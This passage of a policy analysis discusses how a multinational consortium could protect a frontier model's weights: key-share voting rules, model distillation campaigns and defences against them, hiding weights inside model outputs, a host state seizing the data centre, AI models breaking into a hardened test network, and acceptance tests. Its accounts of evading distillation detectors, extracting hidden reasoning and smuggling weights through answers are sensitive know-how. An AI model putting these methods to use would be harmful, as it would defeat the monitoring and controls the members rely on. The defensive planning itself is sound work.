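Thieves have also attacked this kind of rule. In September 2025, an attacker took over a wallet that required several signatures and belonged to the cryptocurrency project UXLINK. The Block's *UXLINK suffers exploit as hacker seizes admin rights to mint tokens* reports that the attacker removed an administrator and added a new key-holder, then appeared to transfer more than $4 million. The attacker also sold UXLINK tokens for ether worth about $28.1 million. According to ChainCatcher, the attacker had reduced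 the number of required signatures to one.

Routine renewals shouldn't need a vote, but the security modules should refuse any renewal that changes the members or the threshold. The consortium could require 80 of the original 100 votes to change the key-holders, except under the agreed procedure for A's departure. Only A with at least three of the other four members has that many, so A, B and E couldn't expel C and D by themselves. As with software changes, the chips should wait before accepting new signing keys, in this case for 30 days.

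The 80-vote rule protects the signing keys better than the decryption key. Chips can reject a signing key that lacks the required approval, but protection of the decryption key depends on the members' own security modules. A, B and E could tamper with their modules and pass the key to a group of their choice. C and D would lose their part in later decisions about the model if that group left them out. They already have no veto over A, B and E, who hold enough shares to open the weights.

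## Limit what members can copy through the model's outputs

A state that leaves the project, or loses a vote, keeps every answer it received from the model. It can use those answers to train another model with similar abilities, a method called distillation. The state doesn't need a key share or an attack on the hardware to do this, because the members agreed to hand over the answers when they approved the deployment.

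AI companies routinely use their largest models as "teachers" to train smaller, cheaper "students". If members B and C let the lease on a deployed model lapse, A can't decrypt the weights. But if A has saved six months of the model's answers, it can use them to train a student on chips outside the project, and that student will run without a lease.

### What a student learns

The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to predict them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for students of its own model, R1. It had trained them on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of which were worked solutions to reasoning problems. R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition for school pupils, and a student model about a twentieth of its size scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek trained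 the same small model by trial and error instead of on R1's solutions, the model scored 47%.

Those students learned from R1's full reasoning, but even a service that reveals only text lets members copy a lot. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of copying a model's skill in mathematics. Training on scores for only the most likely tokens at each step, which some services publish, recovered 12% of the ability that only the teacher had. Training on scores for every possible token recovered 56%, and training on text the teacher had generated recovered 96%. The experiment covered one skill and one teacher, so it doesn't show that a student could recover 96% of everything a frontier model can do.

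Other abilities are harder to copy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary by a developer of the open model Olmo 3, calls the benefits of training on another model's answers "very jagged". A laboratory can gain a great deal in an area where it has done little training of its own, but answers from some models unexpectedly make the model trained on them worse. The best models also learn by attempting tasks and keeping what works, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. The attempts take many chips, so A could get much more out of saved answers than E could.

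Anthropic found in its own experiments that a student model trained on a teacher model's answers didn't inherit the teacher's refusals (*Threat intelligence report September 2026*, 2026). The student could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if those answers contained little on either subject.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had found new ways to hide it, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Yusuf Mahmood told the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

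Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described over 16 million exchanges with the model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report described much larger campaigns.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
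| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), though their makers had published these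 models for others to use.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, so it helps that some of the evidence comes from China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. These documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output.

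The US government has taken the companies' side. In a memo reported by ASIS International, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China and other foreign actors of running distillation campaigns. He suggested that the resulting products might match the originals only on selected tests. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious use, share their findings, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

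In February, Interconnects judged that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' success, but Anthropic had not yet reported the Alibaba campaign, which was about nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and named the crackdown on distillation as one cause. Export controls on chips were another, so a wider gap wouldn't show how much distillation had helped.

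In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the figure refers to Claude's reasoning text. Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, and some laboratories buy saved conversations from resellers instead of querying Claude themselves.

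Anthropic's defences depend heavily on spotting people who shouldn't have access, by looking for false identities, stolen payment cards and accounts run from unsupported countries. A consortium member would show none of these signs, since it would use the model under its own name and with the other members' permission.

### How much E receives in a day

Suppose the members approve a deployment for a million public employees in E, the smallest member. If each employee gets 20 answers a day, averaging 500 tokens per answer, E receives 20 million answers, or 10 billion tokens, every day.

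For comparison, *ReAD* (2026), a study of how distilling one skill affects others, used budgets of 20 to 150 million tokens. Interconnects puts Olmo 3's dataset for learning from examples at 20 billion tokens. It estimates that the first Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange.

| Dataset | Tokens | Time for E to receive as many |
|---|---|---|
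| *ReAD* experiments | 20–150 million | 3–22 minutes |
| Olmo 3's examples | 20 billion | 2 days |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, first campaigns | 150–400 billion | 15–40 days |
| Alibaba, assuming the same length per exchange | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 5–12 months |

The comparison overstates how useful E's traffic would be for copying the model, because most everyday answers make poor training material. A student model learns little more from a thousand letters about parking permits than from the first ten. Someone distilling a model instead chooses questions that draw out a particular skill. But if E used only 5% of its traffic for such questions, it could still match Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens in 40 days.

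The answers would also be cheap. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 20 billion tokens would cost $500,000 and 400 billion would cost $10 million. E would still have to pay for the chips to train the student.

### Rate limits and hidden reasoning

A rate limit tight enough to prevent distillation would also make the service nearly useless. To make E wait a year for 20 billion tokens, the project would have to limit E to 55 million a day. Each of the million employees could then ask only one question every nine days.

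Limits on particular subjects work better. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards made the results poor. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. The consortium could likewise leave the most dangerous skills out of the general deployment, but it would have to do so in every model it offered, including the older one that hospitals fall back on when a lease lapses.

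The project could also hide the model's reasoning and show only a summary. This removes the worked steps that a student model learns from most easily, but *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that students still gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models provide. Distillers also try to make the model reveal what it is supposed to hide. Anthropic reports that one laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests for this purpose, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A state could run such tests for years without risking its account.

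Hiding the reasoning also makes safety review harder, because B's reviewers may want to read it to find out whether the model is planning something it shouldn't. The members could let cleared reviewers read the reasoning inside the joint facility and keep it hidden in the national deployments.

### Watermarks

An output watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. At each step, the software uses a secret key to mark half of all possible tokens as favoured, then nudges the model towards them. Ordinary text contains about 500 favoured tokens in every 1,000. Fewer than one in a billion ordinary texts of that length would contain 600 or more by chance. A student model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the same preference.

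A watermark doesn't prevent copying, and it is weak evidence against an entitled user. E's ministries would publish reports written with the model, so anyone who trained on E's public websites would pick up the watermark innocently. E could also rewrite the answers before training on them. Like the secret question-and-answer pairs described earlier, a watermark doesn't help if E keeps its student model inside a secret laboratory.

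### Altered answers

A provider can also change its answers so that they remain useful to people but teach a student less. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game in which the provider may alter its answers only slightly and the student may choose which of them to learn from. They show that the student's best strategy is to weight each answer exponentially by its usefulness. If one answer scores 2 and another scores 0, the first counts about seven times as much (e² ≈ 7.4).

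Earlier tests used students that learned equally from every example. Against the strongest existing defences, students that chose their examples scored roughly 50% higher on two sets of mathematics problems than students that didn't. Allouah and colleagues regard this as the least an attacker could gain, because their students only reweighted answers they already had and asked no new questions. They also built a defence that needs less computing time. It steers the provider's model away from wording to which a small stand-in student would assign a low probability. On one of the two sets, generating answers with this defence took about 1.6 times as long as normal, compared with 2.9 times for the best existing method. At 1.6 times, the consortium would need about 60% more computing time to serve the same users.

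The political objection is more serious than the cost. The American agencies recommend altering answers for suspected distillers, who are breaking the rules. In the consortium, this would mean secretly giving a partner's hospitals and ministries worse answers than other users. A, which operates the machines, could use the defence as a pretext to favour its own companies. If the members adopt it at all, they should apply the same alteration to everyone and include it in the software they all approve.

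### Monitoring and joint logs

Distillers tend to ask for huge numbers of similar answers in a few valuable areas. A single question looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts form a recognisable pattern. Anthropic detected MiniMax's first campaign while it was still under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

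This works less well against a government with a million real users. E doesn't need to send unusual questions, because it can save the conversations its employees have with the model anyway. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek did something similar by secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passing the answers on to the customers and saving them for training.

Monitoring can also interrupt honest work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false alarm rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's detectors. At 20 million requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would wrongly block 20,000 requests daily, including some from doctors.

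Anyone who monitors requests for signs of distillation can also read what users ask. In the traffic that DeepSeek forwarded, Anthropic found working login details for a Russian government database. E would probably not let A's staff read its ministries' questions. Instead, an automatic detector could run inside the protected chips and report only totals, such as the number of tokens each member received in each subject area. If E's requests for advanced chemistry rose tenfold in a month, the other members could see the increase and ask why.

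The joint log should also be limited. If it stored every answer in readable form, it would be a better training set than any single member could collect, and a thief could use it without querying the model. The project could log the totals and a fingerprint of each answer, and encrypt any full text with a key that several members must use together. The log would then show how much E received, but not what E did with it.

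### A treaty rule against training on outputs

The members could agree not to train other models on the project's answers without approval. A complete ban would be hard to define because a programmer in E may write software with the model's help, and a laboratory may later train on that software without knowing its origin. A workable rule would cover deliberately collecting answers for training and exempt small models built for a single task, such as sorting tax forms.

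AI companies' terms of service have long included a similar rule, which forbids customers to use a model's answers to build competing models. According to Interconnects, however, no company has acted against the smaller developers who did so. A treaty would need to state the consequences of a breach, perhaps reduced service or suspension.

It would also need a way to detect violations. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain rely on developers to report their own computing figures, and that none of them can independently check whether anyone has evaded a limit through distillation. Distillation makes violations harder to detect because a student model can reach a given ability with far less computing power than its teacher needed.

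Enforcement is simpler on the project's own chips. A job order already lists the training data, so reviewers can compare the fingerprints on that list with those in the joint log. For chips outside the project, *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests registries of where models come from and legal liability for unauthorised extraction. These measures might restrain companies in E, but would do much less to restrain its defence ministry.

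### Check that outgoing data are really answers

A could also use the output channel to steal the weights themselves. If A's engineers had tampered with the machines that serve users, they might disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. If each token could carry 16 bits, E's 10 billion tokens a day could carry out two terabytes of weights in 100 days, even if the project had cut off every other route.

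The members can guard against this by recomputing a random sample of answers. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and the project can fix those numbers in advance. A second, trusted machine with the same weights should then produce almost the same answer. Small rounding differences between chips sometimes make the answers differ, which leaves a little room to hide data. In 2025, Roy Rinberg and colleagues reported that such a check slowed this kind of leak by a factor of more than 200 on a model with 30 billion weights. With that slowdown, the theft in the example would take about 55 years.

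The check needs a machine that A can't influence, and it does nothing against distillation, because distillers want genuine answers.

### Wider access leaves less for the keys to protect

The members therefore have to decide how much of the model's ability they are willing to share before they approve a deployment.

| What a member receives | What it could copy | What stays exclusive |
|---|---|---|
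| Reports that joint staff write with the model | Very little | Nearly everything |
| Answers on a few approved subjects | Mainly skills in those subjects | Most other skills and the weights |
| A general service with hidden reasoning | Many skills, with effort | The weights and unreleased models |
| A general service with full reasoning | Many skills, more easily | The weights and unreleased models |
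| Readable weights | The whole model | Nothing about that model |

Narrow access makes the project less useful to members. E joined to use the model, and if it gets only a few reports a month, it may prefer to buy a similar service elsewhere or build its own. A member also has to rely more on the host's goodwill as its access narrows.

The full weights are worth protecting even after a general deployment. Whoever has them can run the original model with all its abilities, study how it works and fine-tune it freely. A student model trained on the original's outputs learns only from the answers that were collected, so it may lack abilities that nobody thought to prompt for.

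Unreleased models are the safest from distillation, since outsiders can't collect their outputs. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. The consortium could keep its strongest model for joint research and deploy a weaker one, so that members could distil only the weaker model. Staff who worked on the stronger model would still take home what they learned.

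Members that stay in the project also keep a lead because copying takes time. If E needs four months to collect the model's answers and train a student on them, and the project deploys a better model every six months (illustrative figures), E's newest student is a generation behind for four months out of every six. This matters little while E can use the project's model. Once E leaves, it gets no new answers, and its best student falls further behind with each release unless E can improve it alone.

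## Test the system against a member that decides to defect

The members won't know whether the locks work together until somebody attacks all of them at once. Member A is the most dangerous attacker because it controls the territory where the data centre is located.

Suppose the newest model is answering users on a weekly lease. Member A wants to give the model to its army, loses the vote and decides to go ahead anyway. With four days left on the lease, soldiers enter the data centre with an order from one of A's courts and tell the other members' guards to leave.

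### The first hour

Like Ukraine in 1991, A now has physical custody but not control. The running machines are the most valuable to A because their chips hold readable weights. If the guards cut the power before the soldiers reach the machines, those copies disappear, and loading the model again requires contributions from members holding nine of the 13 key shares.

If the guards fail, A has four days to attack the hardware while the model runs. The cheap attacks on server memory need a device between the memory and the rest of the machine. A would normally have to switch the server off to fit the device, which erases the server's keys. A would then restart the server and request the keys again, and the members' servers might release them automatically, as they would after an ordinary restart. The members' servers therefore have to stop all automatic releases as soon as an alarm goes off.

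A careful host would install the devices months earlier, during repairs that look ordinary, so the guards need to inspect every repair, even when the inspections become tedious.

The other members would notice the seizure quickly. The cameras would go dark, the guards would stop calling, and thousands of chips would fail to answer their cryptographic challenges in the same minute, which ordinary breakdowns wouldn't cause. B, C, D and E could refuse to sign anything, bring home any of their officials in A who can use a key share, and stop selling A chips and spare parts. But they couldn't run the model themselves, because their eight key shares are too few.

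A court order without soldiers may be harder to handle. The managers obey it, the machines keep running, and the members spend a week arguing about whether A has broken the treaty. They could avoid the argument by agreeing in advance to treat it as a seizure if A keeps the guards out for more than an hour, for any reason.

### What each lock costs A

Nobody has carried out such a seizure, so the times in the table are rough guesses.

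| What A holds | What stands in its way | Time A might need |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights and five key shares | Four more shares, all held abroad | No limit, unless A obtains the shares or breaks the encryption |
| Running machines | Protected chips and the lease | Days or weeks of laboratory work, which must finish before the lease ends |
| 100,000 licensed chips | Licences that the others have stopped signing | Days if the vendor helps; about 1,000 days if A alters 100 chips a day by hand |
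| Older chips without locks | Nothing | None |
| Scientists who built the model | Their willingness to help | Months, to train a similar model |

A needs only one of these routes to work. If A's government can command the vendor, the time in the third row falls from years to days. If A can train a substitute in four months, encryption that would hold for centuries helps the other members very little.

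### Train a substitute from memory

Suppose, for illustration, that the project spent 12 months on experiments and three on the final training run. Member A's scientists remember which experiments worked, so A can skip most of them and train a similar model in about four months if it has as many chips as the project did. With a fifth of the chips, the final run alone would take 15 months. Locks on chips therefore slow retraining far more than locks on weights do. Answers that A saved from the deployed model would speed up retraining.

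Britain took a similar route after the Manhattan Project, and tested a bomb of its own in 1952.

The members could divide the work so that no country's scientists know the whole recipe, but this would slow the research and make mistakes harder to find. Making sure that every member's scientists know enough to repeat the run is more practical. B, C, D and E could then start a replacement on the day A seized the original, and A's lead would be a few months at most. They would need their own chips, which is a strong reason not to put nearly all the computing capacity in A.

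### A coalition with enough votes

A, B and E have 70 votes. If they agree to fine-tune the model for cyberattacks, the chips find a valid signature and start work. No lock can stop the three members, because the consortium's rule authorises their decision.

C and D can at least insist on 24 hours' notice of any order, which the chips could enforce by rejecting orders that haven't been in the shared log that long. If the chips needed a receipt from both C and D as proof, either member could block every job by withholding its receipt. Accepting receipts from any two of five neutral log-keepers would avoid that problem. The coalition could still use its 70 votes to delete the notice rule, so changing that rule should take 80 votes, the number already needed to change the key-holders. Even then, A, B and E could tamper with their own security modules and use the decryption key without the chips.

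The members could also encrypt the weights a second time, with a key that needs all five of them. But harmless and dangerous jobs use the same weights, so every job would need all five members. If each were unreachable 5% of the time, the project couldn't use the weights for about 83 days a year. Most members would reject that. A small state deciding whether to join would learn more from the list of groups that can act without it than from its number of votes.

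### AI models can break into hardened networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and had expected it to hold for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

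| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But a state with its own model would switch off the safeguards too. Results on real systems are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

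The low cost may matter more to the consortium than the speed. At $168 a run, $1 million pays for nearly 6,000 attempts, and an attack that works once in 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed at least once. Alert defenders would probably notice thousands of attempts on a live network, so the members need people or other AI models to watch for such attempts.

The key shares are the obvious target. A needs four more, which it could get from B and any other member, or from C and D. If each of the other four members has an independent 10% chance of losing its shares to a break-in, A has a 3.6% chance of getting enough. If AI raises each member's risk to 50%, A's chance rises to 56%. The members should therefore keep their security modules off every network and have officials carry requests to them by hand. This would also prevent most of the attacks these models are good at.

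### Which parts of the cryptography could fail

AI has also begun to expose weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Better programming won't remove these weaknesses, because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously scheduled.

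The statement doesn't identify the weak methods, so the consortium should plan as if the elliptic curves behind FROST were among them.

There is some doubt about the newer standards too. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published quantum algorithms for attacking lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA and its companion for encryption, ML-KEM. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the attack works only on structures far larger than those in use, and advises people who rely on the standards to change nothing yet but prepare to switch. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. None of these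 results affects a system in use.

Nobody has proved that any signature scheme or public-key encryption is secure, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. Cryptographers trust these methods because many people have tried and failed to break them, and AI adds many more attempts. Shamir's secret sharing doesn't depend on that record, because every possible secret remains equally likely to someone with too few shares.

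| Part of the design | What it depends on | What A gains if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a key into shares | Truly random numbers | Information about the key from its own shares |
| Symmetric encryption of the weights | Nobody finding a fast way to break the cipher | Every encrypted copy it has kept |
| Public-key encryption of shares in transit | A hard mathematical problem | Every share it has recorded on the way |
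| Signatures | A hard mathematical problem or a good hash function | The power to forge orders until the members change the method |

In July, Willison (2026) quoted a comment that mentions "Minicrypt", cryptographers' name for a world in which public-key encryption is impossible but simpler tools still work. Digital signatures would still work there because they can be built from hash functions alone. The members could still run the project by sending symmetric keys by courier.

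For a model in storage, the members could avoid unproven assumptions by splitting the weights instead of a key. With the AND and OR formula described earlier, two terabytes of weights become seven pieces of two terabytes each. A, B and E store one piece each, and C and D store two each. A's piece is random noise that no computer can ever decipher. Couriers would have to carry the disks to the protected chips, which is too slow for daily restarts but reasonable for a stored model.

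### Hardware that can change its algorithms

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency's advisory treated the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than the algorithm's strength, and told operators to decide what to do about equipment they can't update. Chips with a signature check built permanently into their circuits, like Petrie's security blocks, are such equipment.

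For its signature algorithm to be replaceable, a chip has to check signatures in firmware and have spare memory for longer ones. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The chip also needs a safe way to accept a new algorithm, because if A could forge the old signatures, it could send the chips a fake repair.

The chips should therefore require any such change to carry two signatures based on different mathematics, so that A would have to break both. One of the signatures could rely only on hash functions. The members can protect the symmetric key similarly, by splitting it into two random parts and encrypting each with a different method.

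Every update route gives attackers a way in, so Petrie fixed the public key in the circuit. But after the discoveries of 2026, a fixed algorithm looks riskier than an update route for a data centre that will run for years.

### Prevent tampering or reveal it

Ansari distinguishes between commercial actors, well-funded groups and states, and prefers hardware that reveals tampering to hardware meant to prevent it. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count and seal nuclear material. They can't stop a government from taking the material, but they give other governments warning.

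If the members wait for tamper-proof hardware, they may also miss the chance to install any mechanisms at all. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips and could therefore introduce the mechanisms, but they may not hold that position for longer than this would take.

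However, a government that takes nuclear material still has to turn it into a weapon, while copied weights work immediately. Warning is much less useful once the copy exists. Aarne and Petrie point out that evading limits on training means compromising many chips, but extracting a model may take only one compromised chip, which random factory checks would probably miss.

The consortium can set different standards for different machines. For chips that only train new models, seals, cameras and reports are probably enough, because a secret run on thousands of chips takes weeks, which gives the other members time to respond. Chips that hold finished weights need the strongest enclosures available.

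Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's chips. B, C, D and E would have a strong incentive to make one that A couldn't open. They shouldn't also build A's enforcement processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing could let them restrict A's chips in unexpected ways. If the blocs instead nested their enclosures, the extra cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

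### Reports or enforced rules

A related dispute is whether chips should enforce rules at all. Under a verification agreement, chips report what they have done and governments decide how to respond, while under a ruleset agreement, chips block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie argue that verification may be more stable because when one state cheats, the others can respond at once with their own chips. Under a ruleset agreement, those chips would stay restricted until the approvers changed the rules.

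They support this with a simple model in which each state either complies or defects and every outcome is all or nothing, simplifications they list among the model's limitations. They conclude that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A values staying in the project at 60, winning a race against the others at 100 and losing it at 20. If its chance of winning is p, defecting has an expected value of 20 + 80p, so A stays as long as p is below 50%.

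- If the others can restart their own training on the day they catch A, p might be 30%. Defection is then worth 44, and A stays.
- If their chips stay locked for two months while governments argue, p might be 60%. Defection is then worth 68, and A leaves.

The second case assumes that A can free all its chips at once, for example with the vendor's help. If A instead has to open its 100,000 chips by hand, at 100 a day, and the others need two weeks to lift the rules on theirs, A will have freed only 1.4% of its chips by then and gained almost nothing. Under a verification agreement whose inspectors took two weeks to notice, A would have used all 100,000 chips for those two weeks. Enforcement is therefore better than verification when chips are slow to break and cheating is slow to detect.

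It is also better when the first violation does permanent damage, as the theft of weights does. The consortium should enforce its rules on weights and let the other members quickly lift the limits on their own training chips after a proven seizure. Member A should agree to that exception at the start, since its approval will be hard to get afterwards.

### Acceptance tests

The members should run these tests before training starts, with a small model made for the purpose. The time limits are suggestions.

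| Test | What happens | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | A's own police enter without warning. Laboratories from all five members then keep the machines for 30 days | Anyone recovers readable weights, the guards take more than a minute to cut the power, or key releases continue an hour later |
| Lost key | C destroys its key share and backup, and nobody in D answers for two days | Restoring the share takes longer than the current lease, or someone assembles the whole key |
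| Unapproved run | A's engineers, with full administrator rights and the key shares of A, D and E, try to start a job. They also try old orders, a false date and a higher compute limit | The chips do any unapproved work |
| Independent rebuild | Each member compiles the enforcement software on its own computers, using the files its reviewers read | The fingerprints differ and nobody can explain why, or a chip runs a version missing from the log |
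| AI attack | The strongest available models attack a copy of the system while defenders try to stop them | A model reaches a key share or changes an order |

Passing the AI test is only limited evidence that the system is secure. At the price of the AISI runs, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. If all of them failed, the members could be 95% confident only that the success rate was below about 3%, which is far too high against an attacker who can afford thousands of attempts. The members should also repeat the test whenever a much stronger model appears, because the first model to beat Zero Energy came only seven months after the first to beat AISI's small practice network.

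In the seizure test, A's laboratories know the building best, but if they find a way to extract the weights, A may prefer to keep it secret. The other members' laboratories therefore need the same machines for the same 30 days, and enough money to attack them seriously. The members should also write down what counts as failure before the first test, because A will be tempted to count a narrow failure as a pass while a data centre stands idle.
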